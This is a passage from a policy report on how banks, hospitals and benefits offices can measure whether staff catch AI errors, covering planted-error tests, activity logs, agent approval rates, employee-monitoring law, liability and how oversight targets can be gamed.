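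People may answer this question much as they would answer one about trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 AI assessments of skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. For each assessment, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The accuracy estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the trust ratings, where 1 is the maximum. This supports replacing the trust question, since the estimate captures most of the same attitude and an office can compare it with the system's measured accuracy. But it also suggests that some people just express a general feeling as a percentage.

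Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because they could not get a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed, and they never showed participants the correct diagnoses. Staff at work often don't learn the correct answers either. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation may never hear about it, so has little basis for a better estimate the following year.

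An office should collect the estimates before it publishes any accuracy figures, or staff may repeat those figures. Even accurate estimates show only that staff have the right overall level of trust, not that they can tell which outputs are wrong.

### How well trust predicts reliance

There is only weak evidence that stated trust predicts what people do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the relationship as generally positive but widely varying in strength, because workload, risk and the system's performance also affect whether people use automation.

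In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust in the AI and following its advice. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. If the same correlation held in the benefits office and both measures were normally distributed, about 64% of the more trusting half of the staff would be in the half that followed the AI more often, compared with 50% of staff picked at random. Even 64% may be too high, because the paper also reports negative correlations within each of its three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure unless differences between the groups produced it.

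Some trust questions may predict reliance on AI better than others. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. The paper proposes that trust in a specific assistant, reported just after the previous decision, should predict whether someone accepts the assistant's next recommendation. An annual staff survey would not capture changes in trust from one decision to the next.

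People can rely heavily on AI systems they don't much trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said AI systems tend to invent facts, reason shallowly and do mathematics badly, yet they used them heavily. The paper attributes this partly to social factors, which can make asking an AI easier than asking a human expert.

If staff report low trust but seldom override the AI, a manager should look for what stops them from acting on their doubts, rather than train them to be more sceptical.

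### What activity logs can show

Logs avoid the problem of asking people about themselves. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of existing methods, has a separate category for behavioural measures. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) lists the behaviours in that category, including decision time, intervention and verification. In an office, these behaviours would leave the traces below, each of which has several possible causes.

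| Trace in the log | What it would show if staff were checking | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Long review time | The caseworker read the file carefully | A phone call, slow software, or an idle screen |
| Short review time | The caseworker found the decisive fact quickly | An easy case, an expert reader, or no checking at all |
| Opening a source document | The caseworker compared the AI's output with the evidence | Habit, a rule that requires it, or a need for the document in some other task |
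| Editing the output | The caseworker found and corrected a mistake | Changes of tone, house style or layout |
| Escalating to a supervisor | The caseworker recognised a doubtful case | A compulsory referral, inexperience, or a wish to avoid blame |

A missing trace is ambiguous too. A caseworker who never opens a payslip on screen may have read a paper copy, and one who makes no edits may have checked a draft that needed none.

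Review time is the easiest trace to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread. If a caseworker spends 4 minutes on each of nine claims and leaves the tenth open for 84 minutes during lunch, the average is 12 minutes but the median is 4. The office should use the median and compare claims of the same type, because a team with easier claims will finish faster and look careless. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read a 1,200-word file in 10 seconds. A caseworker who approves a claim that quickly did not read the whole file, although an expert may have read the one line that mattered.

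Eye-tracking could distinguish reading from an idle screen, but it is intrusive for everyday use and may not measure trust well. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* examines whether people who trust automation look at it less, a link the researchers' earlier work had suggested but not formally measured.

### Testing whether a trace matters

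An office can find out which traces are worth watching by comparing them with the results of a planted-error test. In the earlier example, staff caught 42 of 60 planted errors. If the log shows whether they opened the claimant's payslip each time, the office can check whether they opened it more often for the errors they caught than for the 18 they missed.

| | Planted errors | Caught | Detection rate |
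|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker opened the payslip | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Caseworker did not open it | 30 | 15 | 50% |

The difference is 40 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 19 to 61, so opening the payslip is a promising sign of checking. The office could then monitor it all year at little cost. If staff opened the payslip on 25% of claims instead of 50%, and nothing else changed, the expected detection rate would fall from 70% to 60% (a quarter of 90% plus three-quarters of 50%), which would justify an early audit.

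The table does not prove that opening the payslip caused staff to catch more errors. Careful caseworkers may open more documents and also be better at spotting mistakes, or caseworkers may open the payslip only after something looks wrong. One participant in *Show me the evidence* described the second pattern: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If the office made opening the payslip compulsory, staff could open it without reading it, and the trace would no longer be reliable evidence of checking.

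Staff can also check too much. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either checking each image themselves or leaving it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the ideal number of images to delegate. They could then count delegating more images than that as too much trust and delegating fewer as too little. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a person might delegate too many images to save effort, whatever they thought of the aid. A benefits office could set a similar ideal by deciding how much staff time it is worth spending to prevent one wrong decision.

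### Assistants that write and converse

Many staff now use generative assistants, which write text or answer questions instead of giving a score or a category. These assistants often give no single recommendation to accept, and staff may make the final decision elsewhere. A caseworker might ask a chatbot whether a student grant counts as income, read the answer and then decide the claim in another program.

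*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how people scrutinise AI answers in real conversations, points out that the records show what users write next but mostly not what they believe or decide. A follow-up question might mean that the user doubts the answer or wants more detail. A link to a source is also ambiguous. The paper cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

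To measure reliance, an office would have to link each conversation to the claim it concerned. Suppose it checks 300 of the chatbot's answers and finds that 30 were wrong. In 18 of those cases, the caseworker's decision repeated the mistake. The office can conclude that at least 12 wrong answers did no damage, but not that staff detected 12 errors, because some caseworkers may have ignored the answer without noticing it was wrong.

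Published figures on acceptance mostly concern software developers, whose tools record it automatically. In a 2025 paper, the company Zoominfo reported that its developers accepted 33% of suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot but only 20% of the suggested lines of code. Both figures describe the same people and tool, so an acceptance rate means little unless the deployer specifies what it counts. In a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers using the tools of early 2025 accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to AI code. Developers therefore often accept code first and check it afterwards.

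Edits alone are no better as evidence of checking. In a 2025 simulation, Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-written draft replies to patients' messages and put errors in four of the drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited, so some of the errors they missed were in drafts they had edited.

### Agents that ask for approval

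An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, changing records and sending messages. Staff may approve each action in advance, or let the agent work and interrupt it if something goes wrong. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission.

As with an override rate, we can't tell from that approval rate whether users checked excellently or not at all unless we know which requests they should have refused. Three common explanations for a high approval rate would each leave different evidence.

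| Explanation | What the office would find |
|---|---|
| Good outputs | A re-review of randomly chosen approvals finds very few that staff should have refused |
| Fatigue | Staff catch bad requests early in a session but miss similar ones later |
| Misplaced trust | Staff miss bad requests even when fresh, and their estimates of the agent's accuracy are far too high |

Planted requests can help distinguish fatigue from too much trust in the agent, provided the software stops the agent from acting on them. If staff refuse 40 of 50 planted requests in the first hour of a shift and 20 of 50 in the last, fatigue is the likely cause, and the office could reduce the number of trivial requests. If they refuse only 20 of 50 in both hours and believe the agent is almost never wrong, accurate information about its mistakes is more likely to help. Staff may also have both problems.

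An approval rate covers only the requests that people still see. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. This is plausible, but the figures come from the product's developer, and people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up. Users also interrupt for reasons other than errors, such as forgetting to mention something or changing their minds.

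For agents, when staff intervene matters as much as whether they do. Suppose an office's agent goes wrong on 20 tasks. Staff stop it in 12 of those cases, a detection rate of 60%, but in 5 of the 12 it has already sent a payment or a letter. Staff therefore prevented the harm in only 7 of the 20 cases, or 35%. The office should report the share of faulty tasks that staff stop before the first action they cannot undo. Lee proposes that deployers also track escalations and rollbacks, in which someone reverses what the AI did. Rollbacks can reveal errors that staff noticed late, but not errors that nobody noticed.

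## What stands in the way inside regulated institutions

To measure staff reliance on AI, a deployer needs the right records, the legal right to study its own staff, and a willingness to learn the answer. Banks, hospitals and public agencies often lack at least one of these. Few deployers have published accounts of trying to measure reliance and failing, so the best evidence comes from related cases, such as how job centres used a profiling algorithm and how hospitals review medical errors.

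### Logs that leave out half the decision

The AI's output and the final decision may come from different organisations. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes the SCHUFA case, in which an outside company calculated the credit score and a bank employee formally decided on the loan. If a lender's file records only "refused", nobody can tell later whether the employee followed the score or overrode it.

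To calculate a detection rate and a false override rate, and to understand them, a deployer needs roughly the following for every case.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The AI's output exactly as staff saw it, with any confidence label | Shows what staff accepted or overrode |
| The version of the system and the time | Separates results from before and after an update |
| The final decision, even if it matches the output | Makes acceptances visible as well as overrides |
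| What staff did with the output, and why | Distinguishes a correction from a change of wording |
| The type of case and a case number | Allows breakdowns, and a link to later outcomes or re-reviews |
| A code for the team or the person | Allows comparisons between teams |

Vendors often run the system on their own computers and hold some of the data needed to check whether staff trust is calibrated. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs only to the extent that they control them, so a hospital that buys a hosted service may have few logs to keep. The simplest remedy is a clause in the purchase contract that entitles the deployer to a regular export of every output. EU banks have some leverage because the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires their contracts for technology that supports critical functions to include rights of access and audit.

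If the outputs are lost, a deployer can sometimes recreate them by running the old version of the system on the old data, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the faulty child-welfare scores. This fails if anyone has since updated the case files, because the system would then produce an output that staff never saw.

The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, would supply part of this record. National standards bodies such as DIN received it for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for May 2027. The standard would require high-risk systems to record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor how the system operates. The provider would decide how detailed the logs should be, based on the system's purpose and the harm it could do. Where that harm is irreversible, the logs would have to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause,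 which could be far longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum.

However, the draft mainly covers the AI system. It defines traceability under the AI Act as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that a provider or authority can verify that it worked as intended. A log could meet that definition without containing the caseworker's decision. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the Act itself requires only remote biometric identification systems to log who checked a result.

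The European draft refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither was final in June 2026. In the version put to a vote (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), the three kinds of trigger for a log entry are normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. VDE describes the human oversight trigger as an intervention by a user or operator. A system that logged staff decisions only when staff intervened would record overrides but not acceptances, the same gap as in the bank capital rule.

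ISO/IEC also warns that logging costs money and can slow a system down, and that developers cannot fully know what they need to log until the system is running. A deployer could therefore log a few weeks of real work, try to calculate both rates, and add whatever is missing before it relies on the log.

### Override records are staff monitoring

A log that shows which caseworker accepted which wrong output is personal data about that caseworker. Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis to keep such a log, and consent is rarely suitable because staff cannot easily refuse their employer. A private bank would usually rely on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against those of its staff. A public authority cannot use that basis for its official tasks and needs one in public law.

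The employer must also tell staff what it records and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data once they have served their purpose. It cannot collect data to improve the AI's interface and then quietly use them to dismiss someone. Systematic monitoring of employees will often also require a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks done before the monitoring starts.

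National employment law can go further. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor staff behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that this covers any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An override log that names staff is clearly capable of it, so the employer needs the council's agreement to use one. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Public authorities have staff councils with similar rights under separate laws.

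Continuous measurement is particularly hard to justify. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down an insurance company's scheme that constantly recorded the work of individual claims handlers, because the permanent pressure of being watched intruded disproportionately on their personality rights. Testing a sample of cases for a few weeks a year would probably be easier to defend.

Reporting results only for whole teams removes much of the difficulty. The log can hold a code instead of a name, a small unit outside the management line can keep the key, and managers can receive figures only for groups above a minimum size. The GDPR still applies, because coded records remain personal data for anyone who can look up the code. The approach also doesn't work for very small teams, because German courts have treated group figures as monitoring where pressure on the group is felt by each member,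 as it would be in a team of three.

The main drawback of reporting by team is that staff lose the individual feedback that airport screeners get. An office can keep that feedback by letting caseworkers see their own missed errors while their managers see only the team's rate.

### Eight errors are too few to judge a person

Personal scores would rarely be precise enough to justify a dispute with a works council. Suppose a loan officer handles 400 applications a year and the AI is wrong on 2% of them. The officer sees 8 errors and catches 4. The 95% Wilson interval for the officer's true detection rate runs from about 22% to 78%, which is too wide to show whether the officer is among the best or the worst in the bank.

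A league table would nevertheless look convincing. If a bank has 20 officers who each have a true detection rate of 50%, there is a 96% chance that at least one catches 6 or more of their 8 errors, and the same chance that at least one catches 2 or fewer. The bank would see one officer with a rate of 75% and another with 25%, although their true rates are the same. It would need about 97 errors from each officer to distinguish reliably between one who catches 40% and one who catches 60%, which would take 12 years at 8 errors a year.

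Differences in caseload also make scores hard to compare. In the benefits office, a caseworker who handles mostly self-employed claims sees AI errors that are harder to spot, and would score worse than an equally careful colleague.

If a bank has to produce figures for each person, as the capital rule requires for overridden ratings, it can pull each score towards the team's average:

adjusted rate = (*c* + *k*·*m*)/(*n* + *k*)

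Here *c* is the number of errors the officer caught, *n* is the number they met and *m* is the team's average detection rate. The constant *k* is larger when officers' true rates differ less. It equals *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1, where *s* is the standard deviation of those rates. If the average is 50% and *s* is 10 percentage points, *k* is 24. An officer who caught 7 of 8 errors then has an estimated rate of 19/32, or 59%, instead of 88%, and one who caught 1 of 8 has an estimated rate of 41% instead of 13%. The method needs an estimate of *s*, which may take several years of data.

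The team's figure is much more useful. If 20 officers together catch 80 of 160 errors, the team's detection rate is between about 42% and 58%. That range is narrow enough to show that many errors get through, and the bank can respond by changing the software or the workload for everyone.

### When a bad result becomes evidence

If a hospital finds that its radiologists miss 40% of the AI's errors, a patient whose cancer they missed could use that finding in court. A banking supervisor could use a similar figure against a bank. Lawyers may therefore advise an organisation not to measure this. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI, but hospitals have faced the same problem with medical errors for decades, and some legislators have responded by protecting internal reviews.

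The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is one of the broadest protections. A hospital can analyse safety problems and send the results to a registered patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot order it to disclose material it prepared for that purpose. But the Act does not protect original records, such as the patient's chart, so a lawyer could still find out what the AI recommended and what the doctor did in one case, though not the hospital's overall detection rate.

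The Act also does not protect records that a hospital must keep under other laws. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court relied on this limit when it ruled, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, that a hospital had to give a patient's family reports of adverse incidents. A hospital that measured its detection rate voluntarily might be able to keep the result confidential, but if the law required the measurement, the Act would probably no longer protect it.

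Under section 135a of the fifth book of the German Social Code, nobody may use a report to a hospital's error-reporting system against the person who made it, except to prosecute serious crimes. This may encourage a nurse to report that a colleague accepted a wrong AI output, but it gives the hospital little reassurance because the law protects the person who reports rather than the report.

Banks and benefits offices generally have no comparable protection. Public bodies can also limit scrutiny by controlling who sees their data. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged little with the society, according to the EDPS.

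A measurement can also create duties to people whom the deployer cannot identify. The benefits office can correct the 26 wrong decisions that its audit found. But the result implies that about 370 other claimants received wrong decisions that month, and the office doesn't know who they are. The EDPS raises this as a general objection to sampling, because people outside the sample have no immediate route to redress. It recommends more intensive sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which would find more of the people affected.

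The fear of liability may be exaggerated. The University of Michigan's health system adopted a policy of admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation. In a 2010 study, Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison hospital, so the policy may not have caused the fall, but claims did not surge under the policy. Ignorance is not a safe defence either, since a claimant's lawyer can ask why the hospital never checked whether its staff's trust in AI was calibrated.

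### When staff follow a system they doubt

A low detection rate does not show that staff trust the AI too much. They may notice an error and accept it anyway, because disagreeing takes time they don't have or exposes them to blame.

Polish job centres are the best-documented example. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared questions from higher authorities. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than 1% of classifications.

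Recording overrides seems to have discouraged them in one case. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes advisers who rarely went against an algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change. The example comes from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022). A deployer that starts logging overrides to measure reliance could therefore reduce their number. Logging acceptances in the same way, and telling staff so, would at least avoid singling out those who disagree.

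Requiring staff to justify overriding an AI system has a similar effect. The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends actions in immigration cases. Training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, and reported by the *Guardian* in 2024, showed that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one with a click. This gives tired officials a reason to accept even doubtful recommendations.

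Targets can have the same result without any rule about overrides. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, issued debt notices that staff were supposed to review. According to the EDPS, many staff processed them without proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices. Training these staff about automation bias would not have addressed that cause.

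In banks, loyalty to the employer may matter too. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals making lending or recruitment decisions. Those who received AI recommendations were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer who accepts an AI system's discriminatory recommendation to refuse a loan may have noticed the discrimination and decided it was good for the bank.

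Even where staff have no such motive, advice can influence them without any special trust in AI. Barot describes a study in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but its quality affected their diagnoses under either label. A hospital that measured only their errors might have blamed excessive trust in AI, even though these doctors were sceptical of it.

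High agreement between staff and an AI system is difficult to interpret. An external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Officers may have agreed with VioGén or lacked time to question it. They may also have worried about being responsible if they lowered a risk score and the woman was then attacked.

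A deployer can separate some of these causes by asking staff to record their doubts as well as their decisions. For example, an office could plant 60 errors and add an "I have doubts" button. Pressing it would create no extra work, and managers could not trace a press to a person.

| What staff did | Planted errors | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode the output | 24 | |
| Marked a doubt but accepted the output | 18 | More time, less paperwork, clearer authority |
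| Accepted the output without marking a doubt | 18 | Better information about the case, or training |

Staff had doubts about 70% of the errors, but the detection rate is 40%, so nearly a third of the errors got through even though someone suspected them. The button may itself prompt doubts, so the office should show it on a random sample of cases and check whether the override rate is different there.

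The office could also test a suspected cause by dropping the written justification for a random half of its teams and comparing their detection and false override rates with those of the other half. If detection rises from 40% to 60% and false overrides barely change, the written justification was lowering detection.

Interviewing staff is a cheaper way to start. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking them how long they have for each assessment, whether they have a daily minimum, and whether they face consequences for going against the algorithm. It advises organisations not to punish staff for mistakes, but still to check the quality of their work. The authority issued guidelines on the subject in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). DIN's table of contents for the draft European standard on human oversight lists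 a clause on overload and conflict, so providers may eventually have to consider workload too.

### Results that expire when the system changes

A detection rate describes how staff responded to one version of a system and its particular mistakes. Suppose the AI in the benefits office makes 800 errors a month, half obvious and half subtle. An update then removes most of the obvious ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
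|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 400 | 50 |
| Obvious errors that staff catch | 350 | 44 |
| Subtle errors | 400 | 400 |
| Subtle errors that staff catch | 50 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 21% |
| Errors that staff miss | 400 | 356 |

Staff are as good as before and fewer claimants receive a wrong decision, but the detection rate has fallen by more than half. A manager who saw only that rate might blame the staff, and one who still used the old figure of 50% would greatly overestimate the share of remaining errors that staff catch. The office should report the number of missed errors next to the detection rate, and attach a version number to both.

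Measurements of staff trust can also go out of date when the AI system stays the same. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model raised too many false alarms. Any earlier measurement of how doctors responded to the model's warnings would have been of little use.

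A deployer doesn't have to start again after every update, because the correct answers to old cases remain correct. The benefits office can run the new version on the 1,400 claims it has already re-reviewed and estimate the new error rate within a day, provided it adjusts for having re-reviewed every override but only some of the acceptances. The estimate will be too low if the vendor used those claims to train the new version. The office then only has to retest how staff respond, and it can do this by planting mistakes that the new version actually makes.

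The institution also has to know when the system changes. Vendors of hosted services can update a model without the customer noticing, so the contract should require notice and a version number. The legal term "substantial modification" is too narrow to serve as the trigger. The draft logging standard defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A planned monthly update could fall outside that definition and still change which errors staff have to catch.

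Banks already classify changes to the rating systems they use to calculate capital requirements, because material changes need the supervisor's permission. A bank could use the same classification to decide how thoroughly to test whether staff trust in an AI system is calibrated, with a full test after a material change and a small sample after a minor one.

### Confidentiality and duties to the people affected

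Re-reviews and experiments use real people's files. A hospital's own clinicians can usually read records to check the quality of care, under the same duty of confidentiality as the doctors who treated the patients. Outside researchers generally need a separate legal basis or anonymised data, but anonymising a file by removing details such as a rare diagnosis may also remove the evidence needed to spot the AI's mistake.

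Some systems cannot be switched off for a test. Banks are legally required to monitor transactions for money laundering, so they cannot suspend the software for a week to see how well investigators work without it. Planting errors is also risky. If a bank invents a suspicious transaction on a real customer's account and the hold on the test fails, it could send the authorities a false report about that customer, so it is safer to invent the customer too. The bank can also keep the system running but hide its alerts from investigators on a sample of files, with a second team as a backstop, as in the benefits office.

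In hospitals, measuring staff trust in AI can count as medical research, which requires ethical review and often the patient's consent. Intensive care units in Michigan introduced a short checklist to prevent catheter infections and recorded the infection rates. Infections fell sharply afterwards, but in 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections objected that the programme was research without proper approval. The dispute interrupted data collection until the office allowed the programme to continue in early 2008. A hospital that wants to randomly assign patients to doctors with and without AI should expect stricter treatment, and should ask its ethics committee before collecting data.

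Where staff may not use real cases, they can work through synthetic ones. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens mentions synthetic data as a way to find out how long staff need for each decision. Synthetic cases could also contain planted errors, but they would lose realism in the same way as invented calls to the child-welfare hotline.

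## How a duty to measure could be written

A legislator, a supervisor or a company's own board could require a deployer to have a procedure for checking the AI, to test how well staff carry out the check and report the result, or to reach a minimum result in that test. The three duties might look like this for the benefits office.

| Duty | What the office must do | What an inspector can check | Main weakness |
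|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Train caseworkers, give them an override button, write down who reviews what | Documents, training records, software | The office can comply even if staff catch no errors |
| Testing and reporting | Measure the detection rate and false override rate every year and report both | The method, the counts and the results | A bad result may have no consequence |
| Threshold | Show, for example, that staff catch at least 70% of errors | Whether the result reaches the minimum | Managers start to work towards the number |

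### Checklists and tests

Inspectors usually verify a procedure with a checklist. Langer and colleagues give examples of items, such as whether overseers have had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them for other software. But a rule-maker could keep adding items, such as the skills an overseer needs and a limit on how long anyone may spend on oversight, and still not know whether staff catch errors.

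*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the AI Act into a set of questions. The questions on automation bias include which design choices reduce it and what information the overseer receives. A firm could answer these from its design documents, without watching a recruiter use the system.

Langer and colleagues describe an alternative, an empirical test in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them. This gives real evidence, but it takes expertise and often several studies. They suggest testing only where a checklist gives an unclear result, which would take less work but would miss organisations that pass the checklist even though their staff accept every output.

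Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, is more pessimistic. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that an authority can see that someone received training but not whether that person can catch the system's mistakes. On this view, a provider can vouch for that ability only by promising to pay if things go wrong. Planted errors and re-reviews weaken the argument because they let an authority observe the ability, though imprecisely.

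*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed standards. It favours management-based regulation, which requires each firm to set up its own system for finding and controlling risks. It accepts performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as an AI-assisted braking system in a car. Deciding whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit is fairly close to such a task, but answering open questions in a chat window is not. A law could therefore require every high-risk deployer to measure whether its staff's trust is calibrated, let each choose a suitable method, and set thresholds only for narrow tasks.

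### What a threshold would need

Nobody yet knows what detection rate a good office should reach, and the rate depends on how obvious the AI's errors are. With a 50% threshold, the office whose AI update removed most of the obvious errors would have failed because its AI had improved.

Chance can also produce the wrong result. If the threshold is 70% and the office plants 60 errors, staff who catch 75% of errors in the long run will fail about 15% of the time, and staff who catch only 60% will pass about 7% of the time.

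Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a threshold that does not rely on a single number. Their scheme covers companies that develop advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, who must explain it without AI help. At least one person has to understand each important aspect. The team can pass, pass on condition of fixing a gap, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work.

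The scheme is only a proposal, and it tests whether people understand AI-written work, not whether they catch mistakes in it. But it shows that a threshold can be based on an expert's judgement of evidence, with a right of appeal. For most deployers, a duty to test and report seems a better first step than a threshold, since the reports would show what comparable organisations achieve and therefore what minimum would be reasonable.

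### Evidence before adoption

Policies usually let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that policies should instead assume oversight does not work, and that an agency should have to show that it does before relying on it.

The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Whether it can do so depends partly on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

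| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency needs evidence that staff can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and expose obvious problems, and then repeating them with practitioners. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if both sets of experiments went well, and would keep monitoring how staff use it. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's report. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where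 city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. It also prevents a common evasion, in which an agency admits that its algorithm is unreliable but points to staff overrides as the remedy. Green argues that agencies should improve or drop an algorithm that needs many overrides.

Laboratory results may not last, however, because staff can become less careful after months with a system that is usually right. Waiting for evidence also harms claimants if the AI is useful. In the benefits office's trial, staff made 75 more mistakes per 1,000 claims without the AI than with it, so a six-month delay would mean about 4,500 more wrong decisions. A short pilot with random assignment would give better evidence than a laboratory and harm claimants less than a long delay.

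### How a target distorts

Coglianese describes the general problem in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review). Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years. Makers of medicine bottles met a standard for child resistance with caps that adults also found hard to open. Some adults left the bottles open, which put children at greater risk of poisoning.

An override target would invite similar behaviour. Some data protection guidance already creates this kind of pressure. According to Green, it treats decisions as fully automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose an office's AI is wrong on 800 of 10,000 claims, and staff override only 300 recommendations, 240 of them correctly. A manager tells them to override 8% of recommendations, so they override another 500 at random.

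| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 300 | 800 |
| Errors that staff catch | 240 | 269 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 60 | 531 |
| Wrong final decisions | 620 | 1,062 |

The office now meets its target and makes 71% more mistakes.

A target for the detection rate is better but can still mislead. Staff who catch 50% of errors and override 4.3% of right recommendations can reach 70% just by overriding more often. If they got no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, they would then override about 12% of the right ones, and wrong decisions would rise from 800 to about 1,320. That might be worthwhile if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a needless override, but an office trying to meet the target would have no reason to check whether it does.

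Caseworkers can also learn to recognise planted errors if the office reuses the same few. A manager who knows the test dates can clear the backlog that week or give the claims to the best staff.

### Making results harder to game

Reporting the detection rate and the false override rate together exposes most of these tricks, since random or excessive overriding raises both. The number of wrong final decisions shows whether the errors caught outweighed the correct outputs overridden. But each additional pass mark gives a good office another chance to fail. If a good office has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent pass marks, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. It would be safer to set pass marks for one or two measures and use the rest to interpret them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual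 cases, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

Outside auditors can repeat some of the office's re-reviews, inspect the raw logs and choose the planted errors. They will be less useful if the office pays them and can replace them after a bad report. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors, barring them from judging work they took part in, and having a separate board oversee them. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, advises regulators to consider large penalties where evasion is likely or costly.

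Unannounced tests stop managers from preparing for a particular week. In Bodkin and colleagues' scheme, teams learn of an audit only when the auditors schedule it, which leaves too little time to fill gaps in their knowledge. If the audit meeting does not take place in time, the work goes on hold as if the team had failed. A similar rule for deployers would treat missing logs as a failed test until the deployer supplies them. Such a rule might have helped with the airports that sent incomplete results for years.

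The office can check whether staff have just learned to spot planted errors by comparing how often they catch those with how often they catch the AI's own errors. If staff catch 70% of planted errors one year and 90% the next, but re-reviews show that they still catch only 50% of real ones, they have probably improved only at spotting planted errors.

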